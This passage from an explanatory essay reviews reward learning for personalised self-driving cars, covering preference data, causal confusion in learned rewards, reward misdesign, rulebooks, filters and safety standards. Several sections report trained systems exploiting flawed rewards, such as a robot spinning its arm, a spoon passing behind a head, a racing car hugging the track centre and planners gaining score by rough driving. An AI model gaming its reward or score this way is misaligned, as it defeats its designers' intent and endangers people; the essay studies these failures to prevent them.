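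Every pair contains the human drive, which is always closest to itself, so that last figure implies that the human drive was preferred in 608 of the 862 remaining pairs. Before the filtering, it was preferred in 912 of 1,166. Unless some labels changed, the human drive was therefore preferred in all 304 pairs that Sun and colleagues removed. There were also exactly 304 progress-only pairs in which the human drive was preferred. If those were the pairs removed, the faster drive is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair, and the test no longer contains any case where someone preferred to go slower when all else was equal. This would also explain most of the rise in EPDMS's result from 41.4 to 56.5 per cent.

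It makes sense for a benchmark of reasonable driving to leave out pairs in which both drives are fine, but those pairs may be the most useful for learning one passenger's preferences. A cautious passenger and a hurried one will both reject a crash, yet they may disagree about whether to creep forward at a junction.

Comfort is missing from these comparisons for a similar reason. Song and colleagues did not analyse the comfort scores further because comfort is subjective and hard to judge by looking at a drive. Yet smoothness may be one of the things passengers care about most. StyleDrive, a method they mention, adjusts parts of EPDMS to suit different driving styles, but a label such as "aggressive" still describes a group of people rather than an individual.

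A reward could treat the two kinds of judgement separately, with shared rules determining which drives are acceptable and personal weights ranking the acceptable ones, as in the temporal-logic rewards. To find out where a judgement belongs, researchers could show the same pairs of drives to many people and repeat the questions later. If nearly everyone accepts passing the stopped car, the exception belongs in the shared rules. If people disagree about how long to wait first, but each person answers the same way both times, the waiting time should depend on the passenger's own weights.

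## Learned features in a safety-critical vehicle

Personal weights can safely rank the acceptable drives only if something reliably rules out the unacceptable ones. A reward that predicts people's answers well may not rule those out, because a planner can pick drives unlike any that people compared.

Suppose a learned reward ranks ordinary drives perfectly, but one possible drive in a thousand is dangerous and scores far too high. A random pair includes a dangerous drive about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the reward still predicts at least 99.8 per cent of choices correctly. But if a planner considers 10,000 drives, about ten will be dangerous, and one of those ten will get the highest score.

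### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers used a known reward to compare every pair among 324 recorded movements, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural network on these comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the network's output.

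| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than the robot trained on the true reward, so the robots did not fail for lack of training.

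In Feeding, almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction, which matches approaching the mouth only until the spoon gets there, so the trained robot continued past the mouth and behind the person's head. A car could learn a similar mistake from drives that all end at or before a stop line. If the drives that get closer to the line are better, the network may learn that farther forward is better, and a planner would then drive over the line.

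More data helped in some tasks. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with all 52,326, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3 per cent. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest data set correctly scored good running above the behaviour of the robot trained on that reward. Simple preferences are therefore easier to identify, even for a neural network.

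### Distractors, mistakes and hidden information

Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. One was the presence of distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Eight of the 13 numbers that described each moment in Reacher were distractors, including how fast the arm's joints were turning. Fast turning was weakly correlated with high reward in the recorded movements, so the network gave it a small positive effect on the score. The robot then spun its arm far faster than in any recording, so this small effect produced a large score. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed.

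In Feeding, removing distractors did not help because the network had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. An engineer therefore can't prevent every such failure by keeping only relevant features.

Mistaken answers also harmed the robots' performance more than the test accuracy suggested. The researchers simulated several kinds of people: some chose according to the logistic model and got fewer than 3 per cent of their answers wrong, some gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, some undervalued the early part of a movement, and some skipped pairs in which both movements were poor. The robots' performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

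Skipping questions is especially relevant to driving because passengers may not want to choose between two terrible drives, and designers try not to show them any. This makes the questions more sensible, but the answers contain little information about the drives a planner most needs to avoid.

To test the effect of hidden information, the researchers removed the measurements of where the food went in Feeding. A robot trained on the learned reward then succeeded in only 4.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 97.3 per cent when the network had all the relevant measurements. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts without observing the food. The program therefore needed this information to learn the right reward, even though the robot did not need it to do the task. In a car, the missing information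 might be the wet road or the lorry from the earlier examples.

In Itch Scratching, the hardest task, the network failed even with more data, more hidden units, perfect answers and no distractors. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added a named feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The network had already received all the measurements needed to calculate this feature but hadn't learned to combine them.

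This is strong evidence that an engineer's knowledge can make reward learning more reliable. However, the researchers knew what counted as a scratch because they had the true reward, and nobody has one for considerate driving. The robots also learned by trial and error over a million steps, which gave them many chances to find unusual behaviour. A car that chooses from a fixed library of human drives has fewer chances to go wrong.

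### Sorting drives to separate causes

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for a remedy that works when a program can only collect preferences about recorded behaviour. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so the program may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

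The IMPEC method sorts recorded runs into a single ranking. It picks the run whose place would provide the most information about the reward, then finds that place by asking a person to compare runs. Runs that the person considers equally good share a place. With binary search, sorting 20 runs takes at most 69 answers, which imply the order of all 190 pairs.

IMPEC had the highest average performance in five of the six tasks. In one task, where the agent had to cross a row of lava, IMPEC scored 17.7 and ordinary preference learning scored 8.7. Choosing separate pairs by information gain or volume removal was often no better than ordinary preference learning. But each result comes from only five runs, and the paper describes the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

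The method also depends on reliable answers. If a person wrongly says that the best of 20 runs is worse than the middle one, the search continues in the lower half, and the best run ends up below about ten others. One wrong answer therefore gives the program about ten wrong labels to train on. And if the agent stops only at the goal in every recorded run, no ranking can distinguish still water from success.

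### Hand-written driving rewards fail too

None of this means that a reward is safe because an engineer wrote it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on cars that learn by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks, six of which produced counts:

| Check | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|
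| The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring results | At least 13 of 19 |
| The reward ranks a clearly worse drive higher | 7 of 9 |
| The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| The trained car exploits a loophole | One clear example |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| The paper leaves out part of the problem description | 9 of 10 |

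The totals differ because some papers did not provide enough information for every check. The other two checks are for results that the reward leaves out and results that it counts twice.

Many of the papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits sometimes conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The loophole arose from the same problem. A racing program was rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track, so it did that instead of taking the fastest line.

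To check how reward functions rank drives, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

The risk check calculates how often a car could crash before its reward would be no better than a parked car's. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points for a crash. If it drives D kilometres between crashes, it earns D − C points, while a parked car earns none. Driving therefore scores higher whenever D is greater than C. With a penalty of 100 points, for example, a car that crashes every 101 kilometres scores higher than a parked car.

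Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say should not have to meet real-world standards. Designers may keep the penalty for crashing low because a program that crashes often could otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to the proper level during training.

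All of these faults were in formulas that people could read, and simple arithmetic was enough to find them.

### What comparisons cannot teach about crashes

Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to learned rewards, since the true reward is usually not known for comparison. An engineer can check even a neural network this way, by computing its scores for the crash and the parked car.

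But even if a learned reward ranks the two correctly, its crash penalty may be far too small. If two drives are otherwise equal and one includes a crash, the logistic model with a penalty of 20 predicts that a person will choose the crash about twice in a billion questions. With a penalty of 500,000, it predicts essentially the same answers, so no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish the two penalties. Yet if the reward is 1 point per kilometre, a car optimizing it would accept a crash every 20 kilometres under the first penalty and every 500,000 kilometres under the second.

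Designers could in principle find the difference by asking people about risk, for instance whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to arrive ten minutes earlier, but few people could answer reliably. Knox and colleagues consider expressing all the results of a drive in money instead. US agencies already put a value on reducing small risks of death. In 2020, the Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life. Using money would let designers set the penalty openly instead of inferring it from passengers' answers about ordinary drives.

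### Planners trained on a driving score

A benchmark score creates similar incentives when developers also use it as a reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares planners trained to imitate human driving with versions of the same planners that were also trained with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD use NAVSIM's older score, PDMS, as their reward. PDMS multiplies its safety factors by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. The reward for a third planner, Qwen-Drive, changes these weights to 6, 4 and 2 and adds a term for staying close to the recorded human drive.

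Under this formula, a planner could raise its score by driving more roughly. Comfort is pass or fail, so failing it lowers the score by 2/12, or 0.17, however rough the drive is. If harsh acceleration raises progress from 0.5 to 1, the planner gains 0.21 with the PDMS weights and 0.25 with Qwen-Drive's. Both gains exceed the comfort penalty.

The time-to-collision rule is also pass or fail, so a drive that barely meets the limit scores as well as one with plenty of room. This gives a planner rewarded for progress an incentive to drive close to the limit, where a small error in another car's estimated speed could turn a pass into a failure. Human drivers rarely have this incentive, so a score that works well for judging their drives can still be a poor target for training a planner.

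The formula creates these incentives, but that doesn't prove that any planner has learned to exploit them. A good way to check is to compare versions of the same planner trained with and without reinforcement learning. If the version trained with it scores higher but leaves smaller margins or drives more roughly, the score is the likely cause. Developers can also limit the trajectories available to a planner. NoRD, for example, chooses from a fixed set derived from human driving. This excludes many strange trajectories, but the planner can still choose a familiar one in the wrong situation.

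### What inspection can and cannot find

Tien and colleagues inspected their networks with saliency maps, which show how the reward would change if each input changed slightly. In Reacher, the map showed that faster turning increased the reward, although turning speed should have had no effect. An engineer who knows what the inputs mean can recognise this kind of error, or one where the score rises as the car gets closer to a cyclist. Inspection can also show that an input is ignored, as plots did for the learned feature that did not distinguish front from behind.

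But whether an engineer finds a fault depends on which situations they inspect. In Feeding, the reward correctly increased as the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The fault appeared only behind the head, where the direction should have reversed. Tien and colleagues found it because they mapped the failing robot's movements. An engineer working on a car should therefore inspect the reward on drives that the planner chooses in simulation, as well as on the drives that people compared.

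Faults caused by rare combinations of inputs are harder to find. With ten inputs, an engineer can plot each input alone and each pair, which makes 55 plots. If a fault appears only when the road is wet, it is dark and a cyclist is nearby, none of these plots will show it as long as the other inputs stay at their usual values. A network with 300 inputs has about 4.5 million combinations of three. In a linear reward, a combination can matter only if an engineer wrote a feature for it, and all the combinations in a small reward tree fit on one page.

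Inspecting the reward cannot reveal errors in perception. If the car's cameras place a lorry 80 metres ahead when it is 40 metres away, a reward with a sensible gap feature will still score the wrong situation. A named feature helps only after the event, when an engineer can see the 80-metre gap in the log and trace the error to the cameras.

### Putting rules in order

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) separate safety from other goals by ranking the rules. They developed this approach for cars at nuTonomy, an automated-driving company. Each rule has a score for how badly a drive breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two drives on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. It never adds the scores together, so greater comfort can't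 make up for breaking a higher-ranked safety rule.

In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane:

| Drive | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: continues until blocked | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| B: squeezes past within the lane | No | Yes | No | Second |
| C: crosses the lane boundary | No | No | Yes | Third |
| D: crosses it on a longer path | No | No | Yes | Longest |

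Avoiding a blockage ranks first and length ranks last. The planner chooses C if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and B if the order is reversed. Researchers saw the same change when they swapped the two rules in planning experiments for nuTonomy's test car.

The car can learn details from local driving, such as the minimum clearance, while the higher-priority safety rules stay fixed. Censi and colleagues claim that the car can then adapt without ever compromising safety, even if the data are adversarial. That is true only if the fixed rules include enough margin. Suppose the top rule forbids only predicted collisions, and the car learns a minimum clearance of five centimetres. It could then pass a cyclist that closely without breaking the top rule, and a small error in the cyclist's estimated position would cause a collision.

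Censi and colleagues measure only how far a drive's clearance falls short of the minimum. All drives with sufficient clearance therefore tie on that rule, and the choice among them depends on the lower-priority rules. This keeps the car from giving up everything else for a little extra clearance.

Choosing the order of the rules can be an ethical decision. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was travelling against the traffic. A rulebook makes this choice visible, and Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities on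 safety and liability.

Writing the rules is also a large task. The company's production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

### Filtering drives before ranking them

A filter is a simpler way to separate safety from driving preferences. The planner generates candidate drives, rejects those that break fixed rules, and picks the one with the highest learned reward from the rest.

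Even a severe penalty is weaker than a filter. The camera-based planner by Chen and colleagues uses a sum of logarithms in which human likeness can outweigh a likely collision, though progress and comfort cannot. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a load has fallen onto the road. A familiar-looking drive has a human likeness of 0.5 and a collision score of 0.01, which gives a reward of −5.3. A safe but unusual swerve has a human likeness of 0.001 and perfect scores otherwise, which gives −6.9. The planner would choose the likely collision, whereas a filter would reject it before the ranking.

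A filter can rule out every available drive, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as braking hard in the lane. A rulebook avoids this problem because it ranks even very bad outcomes. Neither design corrects a wrong learned preference. If the reward wrongly favours short gaps and the filter requires at least 1.6 seconds, the car will constantly follow at 1.6 seconds, which is within the safety limit but may be very unpleasant for the passenger.

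### A driving style as a list of unnamed numbers

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents a driver's long-term style as a vector, a list of numbers with no individual names. Thirty people answered questions about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network converts the answers into a vector, and another converts stretches of driving into vectors. Training moves the two vectors for the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. The system can therefore produce a vector for a new driver from the questionnaire alone.

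The planner receives this vector, a camera image, and the route. During reinforcement learning, its reward increases as its actions get closer to that driver's. This part of the reward has no named terms for safety or comfort.

The researchers compared the system with one that adjusts weights on speed and comfort for each driver. They grouped drivers by their recorded style and calculated an alignment score, the share of test drives that a classifier assigned to the correct group. Ten people also rated how similar the drives were to the driver's own.

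| Driver | In the training data | Alignment: style vector | Alignment: speed and comfort weights | Similarity out of 10: style vector | Similarity out of 10: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The vector captured these drivers' styles much better than the two named preferences did. But the two systems also used different planners, which may explain part of the difference, and a longer list of named features might have done better. With four types of scenario and three test routes for each, a score of 0.92 probably means 11 of 12 drives. The test also measured resemblance to a driver's own style, but people in the simulator study by Basu, Yang and colleagues often wanted a different style as passengers.

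Named terms come in when the passenger gives an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". The reward is then

R = w₁·safety + w₂·efficiency + w₃·comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits and 0 otherwise. GPT-5, a language model, proposes the weights, limits and preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, and experts review them.

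| Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Average speed | Average gap ahead | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m | 47 s |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m | 41 s |
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m | 27 s |

The instructions clearly changed how the car drove. When Wang and colleagues kept the weights fixed, the success rate stayed at about 71 per cent for every style, but the styles were hard to tell apart. With varying weights, the aggressive style was more distinct, but its success rate was about four percentage points lower. The success rate counts collisions together with other failures, so the difference does not show how much more dangerous the driving became. All the tests were in a simulator.

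### Where safety ends and taste begins

Giving a reward a "safety" term does not separate safety from preference. With the fixed weights that Wang and colleagues tested (0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort), a drive that fails on safety but is otherwise perfect scores 0.65, while a safe drive that is very slow and uncomfortable scores only about 0.35. The time-to-collision threshold also depends on the passenger's instruction and is lower for aggressive driving. A passenger who says "I'm in a rush" therefore changes what the system counts as safe, although expert review limits the change.

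Following distance shows why the boundary is hard to place. Some of it is a matter of physics. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the car behind needs a gap of at least

v·t + (v²/2)·(1/b − 1/a)

where v is the speed of both cars, t is the reaction time of the car behind, b is how hard it can brake, and a is how hard the car ahead brakes. At 60 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the gap has to be 14 metres, or 0.85 seconds. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 and 6 m/s², it has to be 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

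Preferring a following gap of three seconds to one of two is a matter of taste, but a gap of 0.7 seconds relies on nobody braking hard. For gaps in between, a designer has to decide how much margin to leave for worn brakes and perception errors. Regulators have sometimes made that decision. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres.

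The people in the car ahead also bear the risk, but their preferences were not collected. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, cyclists and people in nearby cars among those whose interests a driving reward should reflect. The minimum gap should therefore not depend on the passenger's answers, even if the passenger would accept the danger. It can still depend on the road, and the car can use the passenger's weights to choose among longer gaps.

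### What standards ask of learned components

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misjudging distances in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A misidentified reward is such a hazard, because the software works as designed and still drives badly.

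ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for developers to set safety requirements for a learned component, show that the training and test data suit its purpose, and keep monitoring it in use. For a reward model, this would mean checking the data for gaps like the one in Feeding, where almost every movement came from the front.

The UL 4600 standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The developer chooses the design and might rely on a readable formula, a fixed filter, extensive testing or a combination of these.

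These three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157 sets limits on behaviour, such as the minimum gap, and requires the manufacturer to demonstrate to an authority that its system and development process are safe. UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which likewise relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

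These documents call for evidence of safe behaviour and reasons to trust it, but none requires a reward function with features that people can name. Interpretable features can make some of that evidence easier to produce. With a linear reward, an engineer can show from the sign of one weight that more room for a pedestrian never lowers the score. To show the same for a neural reward, the engineer would need a special network design, a mathematical proof or tests in many scenes.

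Personalisation makes safety harder to demonstrate, because each passenger's answers change the reward after the car has left the factory. The developer has to show that the car is safe with every set of weights it could learn. Even for a linear reward, testing only the most extreme weights would miss some compromise drives that score highest only with weights in between. A fixed filter rejects the same drives whatever the weights, so the developer can test it once for all passengers, along with the perception system that supplies its measurements.
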